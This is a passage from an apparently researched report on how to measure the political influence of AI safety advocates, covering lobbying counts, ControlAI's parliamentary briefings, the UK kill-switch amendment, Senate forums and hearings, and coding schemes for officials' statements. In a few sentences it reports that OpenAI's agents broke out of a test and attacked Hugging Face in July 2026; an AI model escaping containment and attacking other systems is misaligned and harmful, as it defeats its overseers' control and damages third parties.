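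*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) notes that organisations provide most of the information in the EU register voluntarily and with little oversight. Rule changes also make it hard to compare years. From 2019, the European Parliament required only members in key positions, such as those steering a law through committee, to publish their meetings with lobbyists. It extended the duty to all members in late 2023. A safety group whose published meetings doubled between 2022 and 2024 may therefore have had no more access than before. Sorting meetings by type of organisation would not isolate AI safety groups, because they would fall under civil society, as with public comments.

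### Lobbyists and money in Washington

Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, counted lobbyists by searching US House filings from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*). Its best-known figures are 1,672 lobbyists for 2022 and 6,110 for 2025, a rise of 265%. About 90% of those counted for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

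Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, reported these figures as numbers of lobbyists, but they are numbers of lobbyist-client pairs, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted individual lobbyists, and found 1,332 in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, a rise of 168%. Over the same period, AI lobbyists went from 11% to 26% of all federal lobbyists. The number of pairs grew faster than the number of people because the average lobbyist in the sample went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7.

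Nearly all the growth came after ChatGPT's release. The number of lobbyists stayed near 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024. Some of this increase may reflect a change in vocabulary, since lobbyists are counted if they mention AI even once in a year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* quotes Keenan Austin Reed, head of the lobbying firm Alpine Group, as saying "Every client has AI embedded now." A hospital lobbyist who discussed diagnostic software in 2021 might describe the same work as AI in 2025. But the search also misses data-centre lobbying that filers describe only as "energy infrastructure".

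Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 2025 pairs, or 82%. The US Chamber of Commerce used 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Unions, universities and advocacy groups of all kinds accounted for the other 1,094 pairs, or 18%, including an unknown number from AI safety groups. No safety group is among the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists, so none used more than 28.

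Lobbying revenue is harder to compare. Bloomberg Government calculates that lobbying firms earned almost $420 million from AI-related work since 2019, including nearly $300 million since the start of 2023 and almost $130 million in 2025 alone. These figures imply roughly $120 million in the four years to 2022 and $170 million in 2023 and 2024 together. The totals overstate AI work by counting a fee in full even if AI was one of several issues, but they also leave out companies' own lobbyists and advisers who do not register. For example, a large lobbying firm helps the AI defence company TurbineOne with its message but has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees are not public.

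A safety group's in-house spending is better compared with a company's total lobbying spending, though this would exaggerate the companies' advantage on AI safety, because safety groups lobby almost entirely on AI while Microsoft lobbies on many other subjects too. Moore estimates that 11 large technology companies together spent more than $105 million on lobbying in 2025, an average of nearly $10 million each.

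Not all the corporate lobbyists oppose regulation. The Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies. Tanglis and O'Grady nevertheless conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their counts cannot support this, because Congress had not regulated AI when there were 1,300 lobbyists either. Companies may have blocked laws that would otherwise have passed, but showing that would require evidence from the history of particular bills.

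### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, published figures for several steps of its campaign in a progress report (Andrea, 2026). According to the report, the group began by approaching every UK lawmaker without an introduction. It briefed those who agreed to meet on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence and asked for their support. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. About half of the UK lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign, and over 110 UK lawmakers had signed up. Miotti credits this work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and reports that a supporter had proposed an amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill.

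The UK briefings are almost impossible to check from official records, because most of the lawmakers were not ministers and ControlAI's staff are not consultant lobbyists. The published figures also don't quite match. More than 100 of the 279 lawmakers were in Canada and Germany, which leaves fewer than 180 in the United Kingdom. If half of those signed up, the briefings would have produced fewer than 90 supporters, not 110. Either the success rate was nearer 60%, or some lawmakers signed without a briefing, perhaps at a colleague's request.

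Even at face value, a rate of one in two is weak evidence of persuasion. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting with an unfamiliar group about human extinction were probably more open to the idea than those who ignored the email. Andrea writes that many had never heard of the risk, which makes it more likely that the briefing taught them something. But a politician who is new to superintelligence may already distrust technology companies. The 110 supporters were only about 8% of the members of both Houses.

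Signing a statement commits a lawmaker to little, and support shrank when ControlAI's allies asked for more. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed the campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. In September, just over 70 signed a letter asking the prime minister to back a ban on building superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that over ten MPs support the cybersecurity amendment. Weaker conviction is not the only reason for the drop, since peers cannot back an amendment in the House of Commons.

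Supporters may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as official recognition of the threat. A colleague could sign mainly out of concern about dependence on American technology.

Evidence is missing on why the sponsors of the Lords debates asked for them. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, mentions ControlAI in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He also cites warnings from the head of the security service MI5, the government's AI Security Institute and the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ControlAI could have drawn his attention to all of these warnings, or he could have reached the same view without it.

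In Canada, the witnesses at the hearings included two people from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Their appearance shows that they had access to the committee. To show that ControlAI's work led to the hearings, a researcher would need to know who proposed them and whether that person was already interested in AI before meeting the group. Committee minutes could show who proposed the hearings, and Canada's lobbying registry could show when the meetings took place, if ControlAI had registered.

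### The kill-switch amendment and what followed

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and member of ControlAI's coalition, proposed the amendment, and ControlAI says it worked with him on it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate on 16 June, contains the full text as New Clause 12. It would have allowed the government to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The emergency had to involve a failure or breach in an important network that an AI system had caused or contributed to, and that created a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

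The clause refers to superintelligence only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, which includes AI systems that can "escape human oversight", although ControlAI presented the clause as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. The power to shut down a data centre does not depend on whether the AI is superintelligent. A minister could have accepted the whole clause as a precaution against cyberattacks.

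MPs never voted on Sobel's clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three proposals they voted on that day, which concerned digital sovereignty, hostile foreign powers and sharing data abroad. The House rejected all three, and the bill moved to the Lords without the clause. Peers then proposed a similar power. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the government publicly rejected that as well, and the Cabinet Office told BBC News that the country could not "simply turn AI off". Peers could still press the matter, but they are unlikely to defeat the government.

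ControlAI next drafted a bill to ban superintelligence outright, which Sobel introduced on 8 September. That an MP put the group's text before Parliament is good evidence that its access went beyond polite meetings, but weak evidence that it influenced policy. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets any backbencher speak briefly in favour of a new law, and such bills seldom pass without government support. Ministers refused to back this one, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they were exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament set the second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

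The campaign came closer to getting what it wanted on international policy. The September letter, which ControlAI published, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) noted that the signatories included 15 former ministers. Burnham later told a committee of MPs that control of AI would be the main goal of the presidency and he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027.

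The timing is consistent with ControlAI having influenced the decision, but other causes could explain it just as well. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the prime minister cited the AI Security Institute's belief that AI capabilities could outpace human control. He also said that AI systems capable of building their successors had come much closer in recent months. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, which gave politicians a reason to worry independent of any lobbying. Burnham had also given his AI minister a seat at the cabinet table before the letter arrived. Comparing drafts of the G20 plan from before and after 11 September, the date of the letter, would help to show whether the letter made any difference.

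Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI shared a draft ban with US congressional offices in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a ban of their own. The shared aim is not enough to attribute their proposal to ControlAI, because the Future of Life Institute and many others had been calling for a prohibition since October 2025.

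### How to test whether briefings work

Comparing lawmakers who had a briefing with those who did not would mostly measure who was willing to meet ControlAI. The European Parliament study illustrates the problem. Suresh and colleagues matched speeches from 2014 to 2019 with lobby groups' position papers, then checked the matches partly against meetings from the following term. Where a match corresponded to one of these later meetings, the politician had expressed similar views before the recorded meeting. Suresh and colleagues therefore do not treat similar views as proof of influence.

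ControlAI could get a much better estimate by drawing lots for the order of its invitations. Suppose it has 400 lawmakers left to approach, and sends all of them its statement to sign. It invites 200 to a briefing in spring and leaves the other 200 until autumn. Half of the spring group accept, and by summer 50 of those 100 have signed, while nobody who declined has. The campaign could truthfully report a success rate of one in two. But if 20 of the autumn group have also signed by then, without any briefing, about 20 of the spring group would probably have done so too. The effect of a briefing on those who accept one is:

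effect = (share signing among invited − share signing among not yet invited) ÷ share of invited who accept

= (25% − 10%) ÷ 50% = 30 percentage points

The 100 briefings would therefore have produced about 30 signatures rather than 50. The calculation has to include the lawmakers who declined a briefing, because dropping them would bring back the bias towards lawmakers who were willing to be briefed. It assumes that an invitation has no effect unless it leads to a briefing.

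If lawmakers briefed in the spring persuade colleagues in the autumn group, the gap between the groups narrows and the briefings look less effective than they were. Randomly assigning whole clusters, such as all of a party's MPs in one region, would reduce this problem but would require more lawmakers for the same precision.

The outcome measured should also be something that takes more effort than a signature, such as a parliamentary question, speech or amendment. Hansard records these for every member, including those ControlAI did not meet.

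A researcher with ControlAI's dated list of past briefings could compare lawmakers briefed in early 2025 with those briefed a year later, looking at how each group's statements changed in the months after the earlier briefings. Both groups eventually agreed to meet, and the same news reached both. The keenest lawmakers may still have accepted first, so the researcher would need to check that the two groups had been talking about AI at similar rates before the first briefings. ControlAI also expanded from the United Kingdom to the United States, Canada and Germany, but comparing countries would be less informative because four are too few to separate the effect of its briefings from each country's own politics.

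## Congressional hearings and the Senate AI Insight Forums

Congressional hearings leave a much fuller record than private briefings. Committees publish the witness list, the written testimony and usually a video, so researchers can count how often AI safety advocates appeared and check what they asked for. But senators and their staff choose the witnesses, and their reasons for doing so limit what the count can show.

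### How committees choose witnesses

The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, decides the subject of a hearing and invites most of the witnesses. The minority party usually picks one or two. Senate rules let the minority call witnesses on at least one day of hearings if it asks, but the two parties normally agree on witnesses informally. Published witness lists rarely show which party invited each witness.

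Staff do most of the searching for witnesses. They tend to start with people they already know, such as earlier witnesses, think-tank researchers and groups that have briefed the office. ControlAI, which has briefed congressional offices, is therefore more likely to come to mind than a group that has not. People known to a foundation-funded fellow on the committee's staff have the same advantage. When an invitation follows from earlier access in this way, a researcher who treats the briefing and the testimony as separate signs of influence counts the same access twice.

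Committees ask for written testimony in advance, so a chair seldom hears anything unexpected. A senator who has already drafted a bill on liability may invite witnesses who favour liability, to win over colleagues and attract press coverage. Their testimony may help the bill, but they did not give the senator the idea.

The subject of a hearing affects who seems relevant. All four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race" were technology executives. An invitation therefore mainly shows that someone with control over the hearing found the witness credible and useful on that subject. Invitations from both parties, or from a chair who used to ignore AI risk, are better evidence that a group's standing has grown.

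### The nine Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, said that committee hearings alone were not enough to address AI. He and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, hosted nine private "Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December. The first was a general session, and the other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security.

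*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records attendance at the forums. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, where they could not ask questions. Only two senators joined the four hosts at the eighth, on long-term risks. Staff attendance may have mattered more, since staff draft the bills. One guest at the seventh forum saw around 80 staff taking notes.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and others criticized the hosts for keeping out the press and the public. One guest, Mike Capps of the software company Howso, thought privacy improved the discussion because no senator was performing for television. Researchers also have no transcript as a result, so they have to rely on written statements, official summaries and what participants told reporters.

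The number of participants varies by source. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives 165 guests, which is compatible with the "more than 150 experts" later reported by the hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Miller's tallies of 127 for the first seven forums, 17 for the eighth and 21 for the ninth also add up to 165, counting anyone who came twice as two. The hosts' list has 174 entries because it names 31 people for the first forum, while Miller has 22. The additional names appear to be colleagues who came with the main guests, such as Nick Clegg of Meta, who accompanied Mark Zuckerberg. Five people are on the list twice, so it names 169 individuals.

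Few forum attendees came from AI safety groups. Under the narrow definition, only Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI clearly qualify. A possible third is the attendee from the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group concerned with long-term risks. Labour unions had 13 attendees in the first seven forums alone.

### Who discussed "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The forum's 17 participants fall into five groups.

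| Group | Participants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Malo Bourgon (MIRI), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) | 3 |
| Frontier AI developers | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI) | 2 |
| Other companies and investors | Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics), Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific) | 5 |
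| Civil society and labour | Janet Haven (Data & Society), Okezue Bell (Fidutam), Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO) | 3 |
| Think tanks and other academics | Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, ITIF), Huey-Meei Chang (Georgetown University), Renée Cummings (University of Virginia), Alexander Titus (University of Southern California) | 4 |

The safety advocates' share depends on how a researcher classifies people. Bengio and Russell are professors who had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. A researcher who classifies people only by employer would count both as academics, leaving the safety movement with one of the 17 participants. Classifying by public position raises the number to three, or four if Anthropic is considered part of the movement.

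Several participants disagreed with the AI safety advocates. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, said it was misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God. Casado, another participant, was from a firm owned by the two investors who later became major donors to Leading the Future.

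Schumer began by giving each participant up to 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would turn out disastrously or well. AGI means AI that matches people at most mental work. Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide. He told Miller that almost all the participants who answered zero had a financial interest in AI, and that he was "a little surprised" the senators had invited them. There is no transcript to check his account against.

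The hosts wanted each forum to include AI companies, their suppliers, academics and civil society. Bourgon's invitation was therefore a real gain for MIRI, because it shows that the hosts considered the fear of human extinction one of the views a serious discussion should include, though not that they gave his view more weight than Ng's.

The forum's date is relevant to the dispute over the movement's setbacks because the advocates attended more than a year after FTX collapsed and 19 days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The hosts may, however, have sent the invitations before the OpenAI crisis.

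### What the advocates requested and what the roadmap contained

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements from 15 of the 17 participants, including all three safety advocates. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, asked for an office that could license frontier AI development, and for an international coalition that would not build AI smarter than people until scientists agreed it was safe. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wanted developers to demonstrate safety before fully training a potentially catastrophic system, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, proposed "red lines" that included self-replication and breaking into other computers. If a system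 crossed one, regulators would take it off the market.

In May 2024 the forums' four hosts published a policy roadmap for the Senate. Most of its recommendations encourage committees to consider or develop legislation, so even a request from advocates that it adopted in full was far from becoming law.

| Request | Requested by | What the roadmap contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for research on testing AI | Bourgon | Funding for federal testing work and the US AI Safety Institute | Adopted |
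| A larger budget to enforce export controls on chips | Bourgon | Funding for the responsible bureau's staff and computer systems | Adopted |
| Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, reported to government | Bourgon | Companies encouraged to test; committees to work out when tests should be compulsory | Diluted |
| Proof of safety before release or full training | Bengio, Russell | Companies encouraged not to release systems that fail industry standards | Diluted |
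| Clearer liability for developers | Bourgon | Committees to consider whether the law needs new or clearer standards | Diluted |
| A regulator to decide whether companies may openly release powerful models | Bengio | A study of different ways to release models | Diluted |
| Research on alignment and safety | Bengio, Russell | Research on risks from AI capabilities, without naming alignment | Diluted |
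| An international coordinating body | Russell | International agreements and joint research institutes | Diluted |
| An office to license frontier AI | Bourgon | Nothing | Absent |
| Government power to stop dangerous systems | Bourgon, Bengio, Russell | Nothing | Absent |
| A register of advanced models or chips | Bourgon, Bengio | Nothing; the nearest item is a study of security features on chips | Absent |
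| A coalition that refrains from building smarter-than-human AI | Bourgon | Nothing | Absent |

Both adopted requests were for public spending. The requests that would have bound developers were diluted or absent, and the roadmap omitted the one power that all three advocates wanted government to have. Some of these classifications are debatable. Another researcher might mark the request for proof of safety as absent, because industry standards fall so far short of it, and the count would then be two adopted, five diluted and five absent.

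The roadmap sided with supporters of AI research by calling for at least $32 billion a year in federal non-defence spending on AI. A national commission had recommended that level, and everyone at the second forum had endorsed it. No safety request received a comparable commitment.

The two adopted requests are also weak evidence of influence. The government had already announced the AI Safety Institute when Bourgon wrote his statement, and senators worried about China had their own reasons to fund export controls. A passage on AGI looks like better evidence. It encourages committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and develop a policy framework in response. Some of that may be due to the eighth forum, but Schumer had already listed "guarding against doomsday scenarios" as a topic in June 2023, six months before Bourgon, Bengio and Russell spoke there. If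 advocates caused this attention, they probably did so earlier, perhaps through the open letters of spring 2023.

### Six hearings on the oversight of AI

While Schumer's forums met in private, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held public hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the subcommittee's six "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024, which included about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on which ideas about AI the participants shared.

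Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses put forward and senators adopted:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Sam Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed similar benefits among AI's productive uses without the caveat.
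- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
- **AI serves American values and interests.** Witnesses and senators presented light regulation as the American way, and contrasted it with China's.

The assumption that AI development is inevitable harms AI safety advocates the most. Russell and Bengio both testified at the second hearing, on 25 July 2023, alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Blumenthal, the chair, took the danger seriously and thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said of a pause, which both professors had publicly called for, "I don't think it's going to happen."

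Leach is openly critical of the industry, and her evidence for its influence has gaps. She gives representative quotations rather than counts, so readers cannot tell how common each assumption was. She also looked for ideas that industry had shaped, which made her more likely to find them. The order of events does not always fit her argument either. Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, but Dally did not testify until the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from him, and both may have repeated a cliché. Leach also cites Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion as a sign that academics shared the industry's optimism. But Russell called that sum a "huge magnet", and a strong financial pull is also a reason to expect companies to take risks.

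Leach's count of witnesses also needs correcting. She writes that ten of the 16 participants represented industry, but elsewhere gives the total as 21, which matches her appendix. The appendix labels eight of the 21 (38%) as technology industry alone. Adding everyone with a second or former tie to the industry brings the number to 13 (62%). That larger group is a poor measure of how many witnesses spoke for the industry, because it includes Bengio, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, and Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman.

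Toner and Saunders appeared at the last hearing, on "Insiders' Perspectives", in September 2024, ten months after the failed dismissal. Senators probably invited Toner partly because of her experience of that affair.

### Hearings after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had arranged a bipartisan briefing for 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack.

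Two weeks later, on 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a public hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The witnesses included Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. Kokotajlo told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence by automating AI research (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He gave them about a 50% chance of automating that research by the end of 2028.

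Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made the more modest request that companies and the government publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators supported him, but that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley used the hearing to argue repeatedly for liability, whatever the witnesses recommended. That position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

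Hawley was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Russell and Bengio in 2023, and Blumenthal, who chaired it then, also took part in 2026. Counting hearings can therefore exaggerate how widely concern has spread through the Senate, if the same few members keep organising them. The attack on Hugging Face also makes the two years harder to compare, because it gave any senator a reason to invite people who had warned about such behaviour.

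State and local bodies also hold hearings. On 5 October the New York City Council heard from Kokotajlo, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. Officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of the four companies that testified could quantify the risk of a cataclysm.

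Refusals like Altman's can distort a count of witnesses. Suppose a committee invites two safety researchers, a law professor and a chief executive. If the executive declines, the safety researchers' share of the panel rises from a half to two-thirds, although they have gained no access. Companies may also skip a hearing because they can reach senators in private, so their absence does not show that they have lost influence.

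### A coding scheme for testimony

To compare hearings from different years, researchers need to record the same facts about every witness. Painter's testimony shows how this could work.

| Field | What to record | Painter, 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The chair, the side that invited the witness, and anyone who declined | Hawley's subcommittee; Altman declined |
| Speaker type | Present employer, past employers and public position on catastrophic risk, each in its own column | Head of a non-profit that tests AI models |
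| Risk discussed | Catastrophe, present harms, national security or jobs, with more than one allowed | AI agents that people cannot supervise in detail |
| Request made | The action, who would take it and whether it would be binding | More public disclosure by companies and government |
| Earlier support | Any bill or senator's statement that already contained the request | Requires a search of earlier records |
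| Later uptake | 0 = none; 1 = a senator endorses it; 2 = it enters a bill or official report; 3 = it becomes law | 1, from the senators' support at the hearing |

Separate columns for speaker type avoid the problem in Leach's appendix, where a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company can be counted in the same total as its chief executive. The field for earlier support helps to separate success from influence. If a senator had already proposed disclosure rules, a later bill that contains them is weak evidence of Painter's influence.

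Two people should code the testimony independently, because deciding whether a passage concerns catastrophe takes judgement. Their raw rate of agreement can mislead when most passages belong to one category. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders each mark 20% of passages as catastrophic, they would agree on 68% of all passages by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.17 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.53. That is only moderate agreement, so the coders should sharpen their definitions before comparing years.

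Uptake should also be measured over a fixed period, since older testimony has had longer to affect legislation. With a 12-month limit, the score for the December 2023 requests would include anything in the May 2024 roadmap but not laws passed after December 2024, and Painter's request would have no final score until the end of September 2027.

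## Counting catastrophic-risk language in officials' statements

Officials' own statements are better evidence that a risk has their attention than what witnesses tell them at hearings. Catastrophic-risk language means statements that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Researchers can search thousands of speeches and letters for such statements, so an advocacy group can easily report a rising count as a sign of progress. The count is also easy to misread, because officials often repeat other people's claims and can adopt new vocabulary without changing their views.

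### Which officials and which documents

To measure how often officials mention catastrophic risk, researchers need a fixed list of officials, such as everyone who sat in Congress in a given year, and a fixed set of documents. If they start from statements about extreme risk instead, they learn only that some officials made them. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched by keyword for statements by American and Chinese policymakers and experts, and chose those that acknowledged extreme risks. They describe their approach as neither systematic nor comprehensive, so their collection is unsuitable for estimating how common such statements are.

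Committee hearings offer far more text. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu et al., 2024) contains 32,435 transcripts of congressional hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024. They average more than 33,000 words each and total over a billion, too many to code by hand as Leach did for her six Senate hearings. However, the collection has gaps where a study of AI safety advocacy most needs data. Transcripts can take months or years to appear, so those from 2026 will be incomplete for some time. Hiray and colleagues also found no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022, the last two years before ChatGPT, because video took priority over text during the pandemic.

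Transcripts mix members' words with witnesses' words. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Representative Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which the Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the technology think tank ITIF, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Both remarks are about extinction, but only Crane is an official, and he was asking a question.

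Coders need written rules for borderline cases. In 2024 four senators warned that advanced AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The rules must specify whether that counts as a warning of mass death if the speaker never mentions deaths. Statements about "loss of control" are just as hard to classify. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the consequences would depend on the AI system's powers and objectives, and some experts see an existential risk if it controlled weapons or financial systems. Under the definition used here, a warning about a misbehaving chatbot would not qualify, because people could switch it off.

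### Separating mention from belief

The simplest method is a dictionary, a list of words that mark a passage as relevant, but it catches a lot of irrelevant text. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used risk words such as "threat", "fear" and "crisis" to find newspaper articles about harm from AI. One match concerned government threats against universities and mentioned AI only in passing. In a group of articles about data and cybersecurity, only 11 of the 20 that the researchers reviewed were about AI risk.

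Dictionaries also miss clear warnings that don't use the listed terms. At a House hearing in 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*. A search for "existential risk" or "loss of control" would miss this, as well as the Democrat Brad Sherman's remark that the last time a higher intelligence arose on Earth, it did not work out well for the Neanderthals.

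Once they have found a relevant passage, researchers still have to record what the speaker did with the idea.

| Code | Speaker's position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Raises the risk without taking a side | Crane's question to the panel |
| Endorsement | Presents the risk as real | Representative Ted Lieu's statement that AI could "destroy the world, literally" |
| Rejection | Denies or dismisses the risk | Atkinson's reply, if an official had made it |
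| Quotation | Attributes the claim to someone else | Representative Jill Tokuda's remark about a witness's testimony |

Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, spoke at the same 2025 hearing as Krishnamoorthi. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that she told Mark Beall, a witness from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, that his "testimony makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, omits the credit to Beall, so Tokuda appears to be giving her own view. She may well have agreed with him, since she then asked whether a loss of control could create an independent AI actor. A coder should still record her remark about the testimony as a quotation and her question as a mention. For a study of influence, the quotation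 is more useful than a bare endorsement because it identifies an advocate as the source of the claim.

Researchers can train a classifier, software that learns from examples people have labelled, to recognise warnings that contain no listed word. For their study of energy policy, Hiray and colleagues used keywords to search hearings for relevant sentences. Two people labelled each of 1,000 sentences from the search, and a third settled disagreements. They found 291 of the sentences irrelevant. The team then trained a classifier on the labelled sentences.

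Classifiers detect arguments more reliably than they identify a speaker's stance. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 80–86% for detecting an argument but 71–78% for identifying its stance. F1 scores fall when software misses cases or raises false alarms. A count of endorsements will therefore usually contain more errors than a count of mentions.

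To check either method, people should code a random sample of passages without seeing the software's results. The sample must include passages the software did not flag, so that the coders can find what it missed. They should draw a new sample for each year they compare.

Finally, researchers should report the share of officials' statements on AI that warn of catastrophe. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that the number of AI-related bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. With that much more discussion of AI, the number of warnings could rise even as their share falls. If warnings went from 10 in 200 statements to 16 in 400, the count would rise by 60% while the share fell from 5% to 4%. Something similar may have happened in Swedish newspapers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles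 about short-term AI risks increased sharply after January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased modestly.

A useful second measure is the share of members who have used catastrophic-risk language at least once. Bernie Sanders talks about AI so often that his speeches alone could raise the share of statements containing such language, but he would count as only one of 100 senators in the second measure.

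### Scoring every member of Congress

In an essay narrated in January 2026 on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of essays from an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one author tried to assess the views of every member of Congress on AI. The author used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the members on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

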